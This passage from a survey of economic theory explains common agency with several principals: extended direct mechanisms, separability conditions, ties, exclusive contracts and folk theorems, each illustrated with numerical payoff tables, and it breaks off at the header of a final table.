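They also prove a "competitive revelation principle". For any profile of incentive-compatible mechanisms, there is a direct mechanism that leads to the same selection of contracts in all circumstances. This is consistent with the earlier counterexamples because one direct mechanism replaces the entire profile here, whereas the counterexamples concern whether a firm would want to change its own direct mechanism when each firm has a separate one.

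### Reporting the contracts chosen elsewhere

Pavan and Calzolari proposed that the agent tell each principal her type and which contracts she is choosing with the others. This report is richer than her type alone but much simpler than a description of the rivals' mechanisms. For instance, a consumer might tell the bicycle firm that she is buying a piano for 0.5, without describing the rest of the piano firm's price list. This avoids the infinite regress because a contract is just an outcome, such as a quantity and a payment.

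Economists call these extended direct mechanisms. Let $x_{-i}$ stand for the contracts the agent chooses with all principals other than $i$, and let $T_i$ be the set of contracts that principal $i$'s mechanism can produce. The mechanism is incentive compatible if it always gives the agent her favourite contract in $T_i$:

$$\gamma_i(\theta,x_{-i})\in\arg\max_{x_i\in T_i}u(x_i,x_{-i},\theta)\qquad\text{for all }\theta\text{ and }x_{-i}.$$

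Their main theorem covers equilibria in which nobody randomises and the agent's strategy is Markovian, meaning that her choice from principal $i$'s menu depends only on her type and her choices from the other menus, not on the items she turned down there. Every outcome of such an equilibrium in the menu game is also the outcome of a truthful equilibrium in extended direct mechanisms. Conversely, restricting the principals to extended direct mechanisms adds no equilibrium outcomes that the menu game lacks.

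The proof of the first part again prunes and indexes the menus of an equilibrium. It deletes the items that the agent would not take for any combination of type and rival contracts, then labels each remaining item with the combinations for which she takes it. Offers that deter a rival but go unused in equilibrium remain, because the agent would take them if the rival deviated.

### An application with hidden effort

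One of Pavan and Calzolari's applications has two principals who share an agent and cannot observe how hard she works. Each principal chooses a pay scheme with high, medium or low incentives. The agent works hard if at least one scheme has high incentives, and the payoffs below reflect this. Each cell lists the payoffs to principal 1, principal 2 and the agent, in that order.

| | Principal 2: high | Principal 2: medium | Principal 2: low |
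|---|---|---|---|
| **Principal 1: high** | 4, 5, 4 | 4, 5, 5 | 4, 4, 3 |
| **Principal 1: medium** | 5, 5, 5 | 2, 3, 4 | 2, 6, 1 |
| **Principal 1: low** | 6, 5, 2 | 3, 3, 1 | 3, 6, 4 |

If each principal can offer only one scheme, the only equilibrium without randomisation is (high, medium), with payoffs of 4, 5 and 5. The combination (medium, high) would give principal 1 more and nobody less, but it is not an equilibrium because either principal could switch to low and earn 6.

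Now let each principal ask the agent which scheme she is taking from the other.

| The agent reports | Principal 1 gives | Principal 2 gives |
|---|---|---|
| High | Medium | High |
| Medium | High | High |
| Low | High | Low |

Both mechanisms are incentive compatible. Principal 1's mechanism can produce medium or high. If the agent takes high from principal 2, she gets 5 with medium from principal 1 and 4 with high, so she prefers medium. If she takes low from principal 2, she gets 1 with medium and 3 with high, so she prefers high. The other cases work the same way. Among the four combinations she can reach, (medium, high) gives her 5 and no other gives her more than 4.

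If principal 1 deviates and offers only low, the agent gets 2 from taking high from principal 2 and 4 from taking low. She takes low, and principal 1 earns 3 instead of the hoped-for 6. If principal 2 offers only low, the agent takes high from principal 1, and principal 2 earns 4. No other deviation earns either principal more than 5, so (medium, high) is an equilibrium. The same outcome arises if principal 1 offers the menu {medium, high} and principal 2 offers {high, low}. The extended mechanisms also record what the agent takes from each menu and why.

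### When the agent's choice depends on more

The theorem leaves out equilibria in which the agent's strategy is not Markovian. This loses nothing if every menu has a single best item for her, whatever her type and whatever she takes from the other principals. It also loses nothing if she has no private information and the principals' interests are sufficiently aligned, meaning that when several of principal $i$'s items are equally good for the agent, one of them is the worst for every other principal. This alignment condition always holds with two principals, since there is only one other principal to punish.

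Private information can make the restriction matter even with two principals. In Pavan and Calzolari's example, the agent's type is A or B, which we can assume are equally likely. Principal 1 chooses $t$ or $b$ and principal 2 chooses $l$ or $r$.

| | Type A, $l$ | Type A, $r$ | Type B, $l$ | Type B, $r$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **$t$** | 2, 1, 1 | 2, 0, 0 | 2, 2, 2 | −2, 0, 2 |
| **$b$** | 1, 0, 1 | 1, 2, 2 | 1, 0, 1 | −2, 1, 1 |

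When both principals offer everything, there is an equilibrium in which type A takes $(b,r)$ and type B takes $(t,l)$, and principal 1 earns 1.5 on average. If she offered only $t$, she would earn 2 if both types took $l$ from principal 2. Type A does take $l$, but type B is indifferent between $l$ and $r$ and can punish her by taking $r$, which lowers her average payoff to 0. A Markovian agent of type B cannot do this. Such an agent takes $l$ with $t$ in equilibrium, so must also do so after the deviation, which only removes $b$ from principal 1's menu.

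Pavan and Calzolari doubt that buyers behave like type B. What someone buys from one seller plausibly depends on what she buys from another, but not on which of the other seller's offers she turned down. They also prove that Markovian strategies are enough under private information if two conditions hold. First, the principals' interests are aligned in the same sense. Second, if a principal has not deviated and the agent takes her equilibrium contracts from all the others, she also makes her equilibrium choice from that principal.

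The reports must be richer still to cover every equilibrium. With three principals, the agent may need one item from principal 1's menu to punish principal 2 and a different one to punish principal 3, even though she takes the same contracts from principals 2 and 3 in both cases. If she also reports which principal deviated, the mechanisms cover every menu equilibrium in which nobody randomises. To cover random strategies as well, each mechanism must respond with the whole set of contracts that are equally good for the agent and let her pick one.

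### Sellers of complementary goods

When two firms sell quantities, the extended report can be reduced to a single number. In Pavan and Calzolari's model, a buyer of type $\theta$ has the payoff $\theta(q_1+q_2)+\lambda q_1q_2-t_1-t_2$, and each firm pays $q^2/2$ to produce $q$. The goods are complements if $\lambda$ is positive. The buyer's marginal value for good 1 is $\theta+\lambda q_2$, so firm 1 only needs to ask for this number. Its mechanism must also specify quantities and prices for marginal values that no type has in equilibrium. These are the unused offers, and incentive compatibility restricts them.

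If the firms could jointly maximise their profits, with $0<\lambda<1$, each would sell the quantity $q^c(\theta)$ given by

$$(1-\lambda)\,q^c(\theta)=\theta-h(\theta),\qquad h(\theta)=\frac{1-F(\theta)}{f(\theta)},$$

where $f$ is the density of types. The term $h(\theta)$ reflects the fact that selling more to type $\theta$ forces a seller to leave more surplus to all higher types. Now let $\tilde q(s)$ be the quantity that each firm sells to a buyer who reports the marginal value $s$. In a symmetric equilibrium with smooth schedules, each firm's best reply requires

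$$(1-\lambda)\,q^*(\theta)=\theta-h(\theta)\bigl[1+\lambda\,\tilde q'(\theta+\lambda q^*(\theta))\bigr].$$

The extra term is positive wherever $\tilde q$ is increasing and $\theta$ is below the highest type. It arises because a buyer who takes more of good 1 also takes more of good 2, which raises the surplus that firm 1 must leave to higher types. Each firm therefore sells less than $q^c(\theta)$.

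Economists already knew that firms selling complements could not reach the joint optimum, $q^c$, when their price schedules were twice differentiable. Pavan and Calzolari use extended direct mechanisms to prove that no equilibrium with a Markovian buyer yields $q^c$, however irregular the schedules are.

### Principals with limited commitment or private information

The menu theorem assumes that principals can commit to everything on their menus. Han and Xiong (2026), in *Contracting with Imperfect Commitment*, study principals who can commit to only part of what they do, such as a public agency that guarantees a basic payment but not future prices. With one principal, a menu of the actions she can commit to is still enough if the agent also recommends her remaining actions. She follows the recommendation if it is optimal for her, given what the agent's choice reveals. Han and Xiong extend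 this approach to several principals and find that the smallest sufficient set of contracts depends on whether contracts and messages are public or private.

The theorem also assumes that the principals have no private information. Galperti (2012), in *Common Agency with Informed Principals*, shows that the theorem fails without this assumption, because a principal may use the form of her offer to reveal what she knows. In one of his examples, principal 1 is of type A or type B with equal probability, and only she knows which. She can give the agent contract A or B, while principal 2 can give A, B or C.

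| Principal 1's type | Principal 1's contract | Principal 2: A | Principal 2: B | Principal 2: C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 0 | 1, 3, 2 |
| A | B | 0, 1, 0 | 0, 1, 0 | 0, 0, 3 |
| B | A | 0, 1, 0 | 0, 1, 0 | 0, 0, 3 |
| B | B | 1, 1, 0 | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 3, 2 |

Suppose both types of principal 1 let the agent choose between A and B, but type A prints the form in green and type B prints it in blue. Principal 2 offers A and B. The agent infers principal 1's type from the colour and takes the matching contract from both principals. Everyone earns 1. If principal 2 offered C, the agent would combine it with the mismatched contract from principal 1 to earn 3, and principal 2 would earn 0.

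The menu game has no ink, so if both types of principal 1 offer {A, B}, the agent cannot tell them apart and cannot match the contracts to the type. At least one type must therefore offer only her own contract. If type A offers only A, principal 2 can offer C and earn 3 against that type, because the agent has no mismatched contract to take. Even if principal 2 earns 0 against type B, she averages 1.5 instead of 1, so the equilibrium fails.

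Galperti restores the result for equilibria in which principals do not randomise over mechanisms. Each principal offers a menu and sends the agent a private, non-binding signal, with as many possible signals as the principal has types. This is enough if the principals leave the final choice to the agent.

If a principal can also send messages to her own mechanism, she may want to hide her type until the agent has dealt with the other principals. In another of Galperti's examples, an agent who does not know what principal 1 will choose takes a safe contract from principal 2, which is what principal 1 wants. With an ordinary menu, principal 1 could secure her preferred outcome only by offering nothing else, but the agent would then know what to expect and would no longer choose the safe contract. Galperti's solution is a menu of direct mechanisms. The agent picks one, and the principal truthfully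 reports her own type to it.

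## 2003 to 2008: separable preferences and the problem of ties

Menus and extended reports make up for the failure of the revelation principle by giving the agent more to choose from or more to report. Researchers also looked for conditions under which principals need only a single offer or a plain direct mechanism. The two main results both require that one principal's offers never change how the agent ranks another's. Both also needed correction or restriction because of ties, since an indifferent agent can base what she takes from one principal on what another offers.

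### Peters's no-externalities assumption

In 2003 Peters gave a condition under which principals lose nothing by each making one take-it-or-leave-it offer. He called it the no-externalities assumption, and it has two parts:

- Each principal's payoff depends only on her own action and on the agent's "effort", which for a shopper means the quantities she buys.
- The agent's ranking of one principal's actions is the same whatever her type, whatever effort she chooses and whatever the other principals do.

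The assumption usually holds when principals compete through monetary payments. A consumer who has decided how much to buy from a seller wants to pay as little as possible for it, whatever she buys elsewhere. Suppose the seller lets her choose between two price lists. One charges 3 for one unit and 7 for two, and the other charges 4 for one unit and 6 for two. The seller could merge them into a single list that charges 3 for one unit and 6 for two, and she would buy what she bought before. A rival's new offer might change how many units she wants, but not which price she prefers for a given number.

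Peters proves his theorem by merging every principal's menu in this way. Single contracts then reproduce the payoffs of any menu equilibrium in which neither the principals nor the agent randomises. In *On take it or leave it offers in common agency*, Han (2012) proves a similar equivalence for agents with strictly monotone preferences. Peters (2003) shows in *Pure strategy and no-externalities with multiple agents* that the theorem fails with several agents.

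A single offer here can be an entire price list, including options that no buyer chooses. For example, the two firms that each offered one unit for 3 or two units for 6 were each making one offer in Peters's sense. Under his theorem, a firm does not need to offer several price lists, but it may still need to list prices at which nobody buys, which a direct mechanism leaves out.

Whether the assumption holds also depends on what sellers can offer. Suppose a buyer wants one unit and values it at 10. Seller 1 offers a fixed price of 4, or a coin toss between prices of 3 and 6 whose result she learns before she buys. If seller 2 charges 9, she prefers the fixed price, because the coin toss costs her 4.5 on average. If seller 2 charges 4, she prefers the coin toss, because she can buy from seller 1 when the price is 3 and from seller 2 when it is 6, paying 3.5 on average. Peters therefore excludes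 price lotteries of this kind.

Pavan and Calzolari point out that the assumption typically fails when a principal's action is a whole plan rather than a payment. In their example, two firms lobby a policymaker by promising to compete more or less aggressively. If the policymaker protects the domestic market, her payoff is $1+a_2(2a_1-1)$, where $a_1$ and $a_2$ measure how aggressively firms 1 and 2 compete, on a scale from 0 to 1. She wants firm 2 to be as aggressive as possible if $a_1$ is above one half, and as passive as possible if it is below.

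### Weak separability

If all types rank a principal's actions in the same way and the agent has no effort to choose, every type wants the same item from a menu, so the principal can learn nothing from a report of the agent's type. In *Common Agency games with separable preferences*, Attar, Majumdar and colleagues (2003) wanted a condition that allows for private information, so they let different types have different rankings and put no restriction on the principals' payoffs.

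Let $y_i$ and $y_i'$ be two outcomes that principal $i$ can give, and let $y_{-i}$ and $y_{-i}'$ be two combinations of outcomes from the other principals. The agent's payoff $U$ is weakly separable if, for every type $\theta$, every principal $i$ and all such outcomes,

$$U(y_i,y_{-i},\theta)>U(y_i',y_{-i},\theta)\;\Longrightarrow\;U(y_i,y_{-i}',\theta)>U(y_i',y_{-i}',\theta).$$

Each type of agent therefore ranks one principal's outcomes the same way whatever the other principals give her. If she is indifferent between two of principal 1's outcomes in one situation, she must be indifferent between them in every situation, because a strict preference in any one would imply a strict preference in all.

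Additively separable payoffs are always weakly separable, since the terms for the other principals cancel from both sides of the inequality. The reverse is not true. If the agent's payoff is $y_1y_2$ and both numbers are positive, she always wants more of $y_1$, but her gain from it depends on $y_2$.

The two conditions coincide, however, when outcomes include payments that can take any value. Suppose the agent's payoff is $v(q_1,q_2)-t_1-t_2$. She prefers quantity $q_1$ at price $t_1$ to quantity $q_1'$ at price $t_1'$ if

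$$v(q_1,q_2)-v(q_1',q_2)>t_1-t_1'.$$

If the left side changed with $q_2$, some difference in price would lie between two of its values, and her ranking would depend on $q_2$. For example, if a bicycle is worth 0.7 to her on its own and 0.9 if she also has a piano, she would buy it at a price of 0.8 only if she had the piano. Weak separability therefore requires the extra value of $q_1$ to be the same for every $q_2$, which makes the payoff additively separable.

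Attar and colleagues give the example of an agent who produces an object and receives offers for it from several principals. If she can produce as many units as she likes, she can accept or reject each offer on its own merits, and her preferences are separable. If she can produce only one, a better offer from one principal may make her reject another she would otherwise have accepted.

### The 2008 theorem

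Attar, Majumdar and colleagues (2008), in *Common agency games*, proved that the revelation principle holds with several principals under four conditions:

- The agent's preferences are separable.
- Contracts are deterministic, so each message leads to a definite outcome and not to a lottery.
- The game is finite.
- Payoffs are generic, which roughly means that no two of them are equal by coincidence.

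In a finite table of payoffs drawn at random from a continuous range, two entries are equal with probability zero. A result for generic payoffs may fail in tables with equal entries. The 2003 draft did not restrict its result to generic payoffs, but the 2006 version, *Common Agency Games with Separable Preferences* (Attar, Piaser and Porteiro, 2006), limited it to "finite generic games".

The main step is that a rival's deviation cannot make the agent take an unused offer. By the menu theorem, it is enough to consider two principals who offer menus $T_1$ and $T_2$. Suppose the agent has no ties and nobody randomises.

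1. Each type $\theta$ has one favourite item in $T_1$, which we can call $b_1(\theta)$. By weak separability, it is the same item whatever she takes from principal 2.
2. She always takes it. If she took some other item $x$ from principal 1 and $y_2$ from principal 2, she could keep $y_2$, exchange $x$ for $b_1(\theta)$ and be better off.
3. Now let principal 2 deviate to another menu, $T_2'$. Type $\theta$ still takes $b_1(\theta)$ from principal 1, because step 2 holds for any menu that principal 2 might offer.
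4. An item on $T_1$ that no type takes in equilibrium is therefore an item that no type takes after the deviation. Delete all such items. If $b_2'(\theta)$ is type $\theta$'s favourite item in $T_2'$ and $V_2$ is principal 2's payoff, the deviation earns principal 2

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[V_2\bigl(b_1(\theta),\,b_2'(\theta),\,\theta\bigr)\bigr]$$

both before and after the deletion. It did not pay before, so it does not pay now.

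5. Do the same with $T_2$, then label each remaining item with the types that take it. The result is a pair of direct mechanisms. Truthful reporting is optimal because each type's favourite items are still available.

The proof holds however much principal 2 cares about what principal 1 gives the agent, because principal 2 cannot change it. But step 1 fails in Martimort and Stole's 3-by-3 game, because the agent's favourite item in {B, C} changes from B to C when the rival switches to A.

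Attar and colleagues also prove the converse, that an equilibrium in direct mechanisms survives when principals can use larger sets of messages. This follows because a principal who takes her rivals' mechanisms as given never needs more than a direct mechanism.

### An agent who doesn't care

The proof relies on each type of the agent having a single favourite item. The following example, constructed for illustration, shows what can happen when the agent has several favourites. Two principals each choose whether to cooperate or defect. The agent has only one type and gets 0 whatever happens. The table lists the payoffs of principal 1 and principal 2, which form a prisoner's dilemma.

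| | Principal 2 cooperates | Principal 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Principal 1 cooperates** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Principal 1 defects** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

With direct mechanisms, the agent has nothing to report, so each principal commits to one action. Defecting earns a principal 1 more than cooperating, whatever the other does. Both therefore defect and earn 1.

Now suppose each principal offers the agent both actions. The agent plans to choose cooperation from both, but if either principal removes cooperation from her menu, the agent will choose defection from the other. If principal 1 offers only defection, hoping to earn 3, the agent chooses defection from principal 2 as well, and principal 1 earns 1 instead of 2. If she offers only cooperation, she cannot earn more than 2. The two menus therefore form an equilibrium in which both principals cooperate.

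The agent's plan is credible because every choice gives her 0 and is therefore optimal. Her preferences are also weakly separable, because she never strictly prefers anything, so the condition in the definition never applies. The example is therefore a counterexample to the theorem in the 2003 draft. It does not contradict the 2008 theorem, because a payoff of 0 in every cell is not generic.

Cooperation depends on the ties being exact. Suppose the agent gets an extra 0.01 for each principal from whom she chooses cooperation. If principal 1 offers only defection, the agent now chooses cooperation from principal 2, and principal 1 earns 3. If she instead gets the extra 0.01 for each defection, she chooses defection from both principals from the start. In both cases her preferences are still separable, but she can no longer punish a deviation.

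The example also depends on principals caring about each other's outcomes. If principal 1's payoff depended only on her own action, the agent could not hurt her by choosing defection from principal 2. More generally, suppose the agent's preferences are weakly separable but have ties, nobody randomises, and each principal cares only about her own outcome and the agent's type. Then we can delete the unused offers from all the menus and, after any deviation, let the agent take the same item from the deviating principal as under the old menus. Separability makes this choice optimal, and the deviating principal earns the same as she would have with those menus.

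Peters gives a similar example in which the agent's indifference hurts the principals. Each principal chooses $a$ or $b$. Both earn 3 if both choose $b$, and 0 if both choose $a$. If they differ, the one who chooses $a$ earns 2 and the other earns 1. Each principal does better by choosing $b$ whatever the other chooses, so with single offers both earn 3. But if both offer $\{a,b\}$, the agent can choose $a$ from principal 1 and $b$ from principal 2, which gives them 2 and 1. If principal 1 then offers only $b$, the agent chooses $a$ from principal 2, and principal 1 earns 1.

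Peters notes that when the agent is indifferent to everything, menus can support any outcome that gives each principal at least her maximin payoff, the most she can guarantee herself. That payoff is 1 in both this game and the prisoner's dilemma.

Ties also let the agent toss a coin to choose for the principals, as in the delivery example. In another of Peters's examples, two principals each earn 5 if they both choose A, 1 if they both choose B, and 0 if they differ. The agent is again indifferent. She tosses a coin and chooses A from both or B from both, which earns each principal 3 on average. If one principal removes B from her menu to try to secure 5 every time, the agent can still choose B from the other principal, and both earn 0.

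The randomness can also come from the principals' menus. Suppose each principal has a third action, C, which earns both of them 0 whatever the other does. Each principal offers {A, B} or {A, B, C} with equal probability. The agent chooses A from both menus if they are the same and B from both if they differ. The principals again earn 3 on average, even though the agent follows a fixed rule. Peters uses this example to explain why his theorem must restrict random contracts as well as random choices by the agent.

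### Why contracts must be deterministic

Lotteries can create ties even when the payoffs from definite outcomes are generic. For example, an agent who values three actions at 0, 1 and 2 is indifferent between the middle one and a coin toss between the other two. A principal can also adjust the odds of a lottery until the agent is indifferent.

Lotteries can also reverse a ranking that looked separable. In this example, principal 1 can choose A, B or C, and principal 2 can choose left or right. The table lists the agent's payoff from each combination.

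| Principal 2's action | A | B | C | Coin toss between A and C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 0 | 1 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Right | 0 | 2 | 3 | 1.5 |

The agent always ranks C first, B second and A last. But she prefers the coin toss to B when principal 2 chooses left, and B to the coin toss when principal 2 chooses right. If principal 1 offers both B and the coin toss, the agent's choice between them depends on what principal 2 chooses, so the coin toss can serve as an unused offer.

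Attar and colleagues extend their result to random strategies by requiring the agent's ranking of lotteries to be separable too. Additively separable payoffs meet this requirement when the principals' lotteries are independent, because each principal's lottery then contributes a separate term to the agent's expected payoff. Piaser (2008), in *Stochastic and Deterministic Menus in Common Agency games*, gives an example without private information or hidden effort in which an equilibrium stops being one once principals can offer random menus.

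### Ties that depend on the rival

In *Negotiation and take-it or leave-it in common agency with non-contractible actions*, Attar, Piaser and Porteiro (2007) identified another problem with Peters's assumption, which concerns ties. It arises when principals cannot base their contracts on the agent's effort, as when an employer cannot observe how hard someone works. An agent may rank one item at least as high as another in every situation but strictly prefer it in only some of them. In the others she is indifferent and may choose either item, so her choice may change even though her weak ranking does not.

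*A note on Common Agency models of moral hazard* (Attar, Piaser and Porteiro, 2007) gives an example in which principal 1 can give $b$ or $c$ and principal 2 can give A or B. Each also has a third option that plays no part in the argument. The agent then chooses one of two effort levels, which we call high and low. Each cell lists the payoffs of principal 1, principal 2 and the agent when the agent chooses her best effort.

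| | Principal 2: A | Principal 2: B |
|---|---|---|
| **Principal 1: $b$** | 1, 3, 4 (low effort) | 4, 2, 5 (high effort) |
| **Principal 1: $c$** | 3, 1, 5 (high effort) | 3, 2, 5 (high effort) |

For a given level of effort, each principal's payoff depends only on her own action. The agent likes $c$ at least as much as $b$ in every situation. So both parts of Peters's assumption seem to hold if the second part allows ties.

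Suppose principal 1 offers only $b$ and principal 2 offers B. Principal 2 can switch to A, which leads the agent to choose low effort and raises principal 2's payoff from 2 to 3. But if principal 1 offers both $b$ and $c$, the agent can take $b$ as long as principal 2 offers B, since $b$ and $c$ then each give her 5. If principal 2 switches to A, the agent strictly prefers $c$, which gives her 5 instead of 4. She then chooses high effort, and principal 2 earns 1. The outcome with payoffs of 4, 2 and 5 is therefore an equilibrium with menus but not with single offers.

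Weak separability, extended to cover effort, rules out this example. With high effort, the agent strictly prefers $c$ to $b$ when principal 2 gives A, so she would also have to strictly prefer $c$ to $b$ when principal 2 gives B. Attar and colleagues (2003) call this extended condition strong separability. It requires that the agent's ranking of each principal's outcomes not depend on her effort or on what the other principals give.

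Peters published an erratum in 2007. According to Attar and colleagues, it requires the whole set of the agent's best choices from each menu not to depend on her effort or on the other offers. In the example, that set is $\{b,c\}$ when principal 2 gives B but only $\{c\}$ when principal 2 gives A.

Attar and colleagues also prove a version without ties, in which any change in a principal's offer or in the agent's effort changes the agent's payoff. Single offers are then enough if the best item on each menu never depends on effort or on the other principals, even when the principals care about each other's actions. They acknowledge that no existing model of common agency with hidden effort satisfies these conditions, and conclude that the usual restriction to single offers has only very weak support in such models.

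A different problem arises when principals can observe effort and contract on it. A counterexample in the 2003 draft by Attar and colleagues has an agent with two types and two observable actions. Each principal promises one outcome if the agent takes the first action and another if she takes the second. With direct mechanisms, principal 2 gains by giving the same outcome whatever the agent does, which leads one type to switch actions and misreport her type. Principal 1 can prevent this by adding an unused option that is available only after the second action. The agent's preferences are strongly separable, but her action links the principals' contracts because it affects what she gets from both.

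### Unused offers that another type would use

An agent can enforce cooperation without ties. In *Direct Mechanisms, Menus and Latent Contracts*, Piaser (2007) gives an example that resembles the prisoner's dilemma, but the agent is better off when both principals give her the same thing. She has one type, and each cell lists the payoffs of principal 1, principal 2 and the agent.

| | Principal 2: X | Principal 2: Y |
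|---|---|---|
| **Principal 1: X** | 2, 2, 3 | 0, 3, 1 |
| **Principal 1: Y** | 1, 0, 1 | 1, 1, 2 |

With single offers, the only equilibrium without randomisation is (Y, Y), because principal 2 would respond to X by switching to Y. If both principals offer {X, Y}, the agent takes X from both and everyone is better off. If principal 2 then removes X, the agent takes Y from principal 1 as well, and principal 2 earns 1 instead of 2. The agent is never indifferent between two of a principal's actions here, but her preferences are not separable, because how she ranks those actions depends on what the other principal gives her.

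Piaser then adds a second, equally likely type of agent, with a different table of payoffs.

| | Principal 2: X | Principal 2: Y |
|---|---|---|
| **Principal 1: X** | 0, 1, 2 | 1, 0, 1 |
| **Principal 1: Y** | 0, 3, 1 | 2, 2, 3 |

When both principals offer {X, Y}, the original type takes X from both and the new type takes Y from both. Each principal earns 2. Neither type has separable preferences, but direct mechanisms now give the same outcome. Each principal asks for the agent's type and gives X to the original type and Y to the new one.

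Suppose principal 2 deviates and gives Y to everyone. The original type now wants Y from principal 1 too, and she can get it by claiming to be the new type. Principal 2 then earns 1 from the original type and 2 from the new one, an average of 1.5. A direct mechanism would have deleted Y when there was only one type, because she didn't use it in equilibrium, but it keeps Y here because the new type does. Piaser proves more generally that if nobody randomises and every item on every menu is one that some type takes in equilibrium, truthful direct mechanisms can reproduce the equilibrium, whether or not the agent's preferences are separable.

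## 2010 to 2025: exclusive contracts and markets with several consumers

The conditions in the previous section apply to a single agent who can contract with all the principals at once. But a driver usually insures her car with only one company, and that company has many other customers. When contracts are exclusive and there is only one agent, direct mechanisms miss only equilibria that depend on how she breaks ties. With several agents, direct mechanisms can miss many more equilibria, even if the agents' preferences are separable, because a principal can make what one agent gets depend on what the other agents say.

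### Exclusive contracts with one agent

Competition is exclusive if an agent can sign with at most one principal and communicates only with that principal. Economists assume exclusivity in models of insurance, competing auctions and job search, where they usually restrict principals to direct mechanisms. In *On Competing Mechanisms under Exclusive Competition*, Attar, Campioni and Piaser (2015) studied whether this restriction is justified.

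If the agent's payoff depends only on what she gets from the principal she signs with, her favourite item on principal 1's menu is the same whatever principal 2 offers. Principal 2 can influence only whether she signs with principal 1.

A direct mechanism can now include an offer that nobody accepts but that still deters a rival. For example, suppose two shops sell the same bicycle at its cost of 0.5, and the consumer buys from shop 2. Shop 1's unused offer stops shop 2 from charging more. Shop 1's direct mechanism includes this offer because it specifies what each type of consumer would get by coming to shop 1, including types who buy elsewhere in equilibrium.

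The remaining difficulty arises when the agent has several optimal responses. An equilibrium is strongly robust if no principal can gain by deviating, whichever optimal response the agent chooses. Attar and colleagues prove that, with one agent and exclusive competition, truthful direct mechanisms can reproduce every strongly robust equilibrium outcome.

They also give an example of an equilibrium that is not strongly robust. The agent is type A or type B with equal probability. If she signs with principal 1, the payoffs of principal 1 and the agent are as follows.

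| Principal 1's action | Type A | Type B |
|---|---|---|
| x | −5, 5 | 5, 5 |
| y | 6, 4 | 0, 4 |
| z | 5, 5 | −5, 5 |

If the agent signs with principal 2, type A gets 3, type B gets 4 and principal 1 gets 0. Suppose principal 1 offers only y. Type A accepts, while type B is indifferent and signs with principal 2, so principal 1 earns 3 on average. Principal 1 would earn 5 if she offered x and z and the agent took z as type A and x as type B. But both types are indifferent between x and z. If they plan to take the same one, principal 1 would earn 0 by offering x and z, so she keeps offering y. With direct mechanisms, an indifferent agent must tell the truth. Principal 1 can therefore deviate and earn 5, so the equilibrium no longer exists.

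### Two customers and a monopoly insurer

With several agents, direct mechanisms can miss equilibria for another reason. In the published version, Attar, Campioni and Piaser (2018) consider two insurers and two consumers, where each consumer may be a high or a low risk. The numerical example below has only one type of consumer.

Each consumer has 100 and loses all of it with probability one half. Her utility is the square root of her wealth, so without insurance her expected utility is $0.5\times10=5$, the same as having 25 for certain. An insurer that leaves her with $w$ for certain earns $50-w$ on average. A monopolist would leave her with 25 and earn 25. No contract can leave a consumer with more than 100.

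With direct mechanisms, insurer 1 cannot keep a monopoly on these terms. The consumers have nothing to report, so each gets 25 if both sign with insurer 1. If insurer 2 offers 26, each consumer prefers to switch if the other stays with insurer 1. Insurer 2 therefore attracts at least one consumer with positive probability, and earns 24 on each one it attracts.

Now suppose insurer 1 adds a box to its form. If both consumers sign with insurer 1 and tick the box, each gets 100 for certain. If only one ticks it, she gets no insurance. As long as insurer 2 offers nothing, both leave the box empty, since neither gains by ticking it alone. If insurer 2 makes any offer, both sign with insurer 1 and tick the box. Insurer 2 cannot offer more than 100, so it attracts nobody. Insurer 1 keeps its monopoly and never pays the 100.

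This wouldn't work with one consumer, because she would tick the box straight away. With two, the monopoly lasts only if they fail to coordinate until a rival appears. Both ticking the box is also an equilibrium before insurer 2 makes an offer, and both consumers would prefer it.

Even when principals can use lotteries, direct mechanisms can miss some equilibrium payoffs. In *Competing Mechanisms and Folk Theorems*, Attar, Campioni and colleagues (2019) give an example with exclusive contracts, two agents and no private information. With direct mechanisms, principal 2 earns 10 in every equilibrium in which the principals don't randomise over mechanisms. If one agent can send one extra message to principal 1, principal 2 can earn any amount from 0 to 10 in equilibrium. If principal 2 deviates, the extra message can make the agents choose at random which principal to join. Sometimes both or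 neither join her, and she then makes a large loss.

Models with direct mechanisms may therefore miss equilibria, but Attar, Campioni and Piaser show that many of the equilibria found in these models survive when principals can use any mechanism. This holds for a truthful equilibrium if it is strongly robust, no principal randomises over mechanisms, and agents communicate only with the principal they join. If an agent who has signed with principal 1 can still message principal 2, those messages are like hidden actions that affect principal 1 but that she cannot control.

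### Agents who report a deviation

Suppose every agent can communicate with every principal. If each agent's terms depend only on her own messages, as when a shop posts one price list for everybody, menus are still enough. Yamashita's early working paper *Recommendation Mechanisms and Mechanism Design with Multiple Principals, and Multiple Agents* attributes this result to Seungjin Han. But if a principal can make one agent's terms depend on what others report, it can ask all the agents about its rivals and compare their answers.

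Yamashita (2010), in *Mechanism Games With Multiple Principals and Three or More Agents*, uses this idea to describe the equilibria. Each agent reports her type to principal $j$ and recommends a direct mechanism $d_j$. With $I$ agents, the principal's decision is

$$
x_j=\begin{cases}
d_j(\theta^1,\dots,\theta^I) & \text{if at least } I-1 \text{ agents recommend } d_j,\\
\bar x_j & \text{otherwise,}
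\end{cases}
$$

where $\theta^i$ is the type that agent $i$ reports and $\bar x_j$ is a fixed decision. If all the agents plan to make the same recommendation, no single agent can change which mechanism the principal uses. This requires at least three agents. With two, a disagreement wouldn't tell the principal which of them had departed from the plan.

For example, in the prisoner's dilemma from the previous section, each principal earns 2 if both cooperate, 1 if both defect and 3 if she alone defects. Suppose there are three agents, each of whom gets 0.01 for every principal who defects. With a single agent, a payment like this ruled out cooperation. Suppose also that each principal does what at least two of the three agents recommend. The agents recommend cooperation to both principals, but if one principal changes her mechanism, they all recommend defection to the other, so the principal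 who deviated earns at most 1 instead of 2. The agents would all prefer defection from the start, but none of them can bring it about alone.

The agents' payoffs here are additively separable and have no ties, so the conditions that made direct mechanisms sufficient with one agent are not enough with three. However, each agent votes for cooperation only because her vote makes no difference, and she would recommend defection if she thought it might be decisive. An equilibrium concept that excluded such votes would also exclude this equilibrium.

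Yamashita's theorem is that an outcome is possible in a pure-strategy equilibrium if and only if it is incentive compatible and gives each principal at least a certain threshold payoff. The threshold is roughly the lowest payoff the others can hold her to when she responds as well as she can, which is 1 in the prisoner's dilemma. Economists call results like this folk theorems, after similar results for repeated games. Unlike Peters's similar result for one indifferent agent, Yamashita's allows agents with strong preferences.

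These punishments can fail when contracts are exclusive, as Attar and colleagues show in another example from their 2019 paper. Of the three agents, agent 1 always joins principal 1 and the other two always join principal 2. Each cell lists the payoffs of principals 1 and 2.

| | Principal 2: C | Principal 2: D |
|---|---|---|
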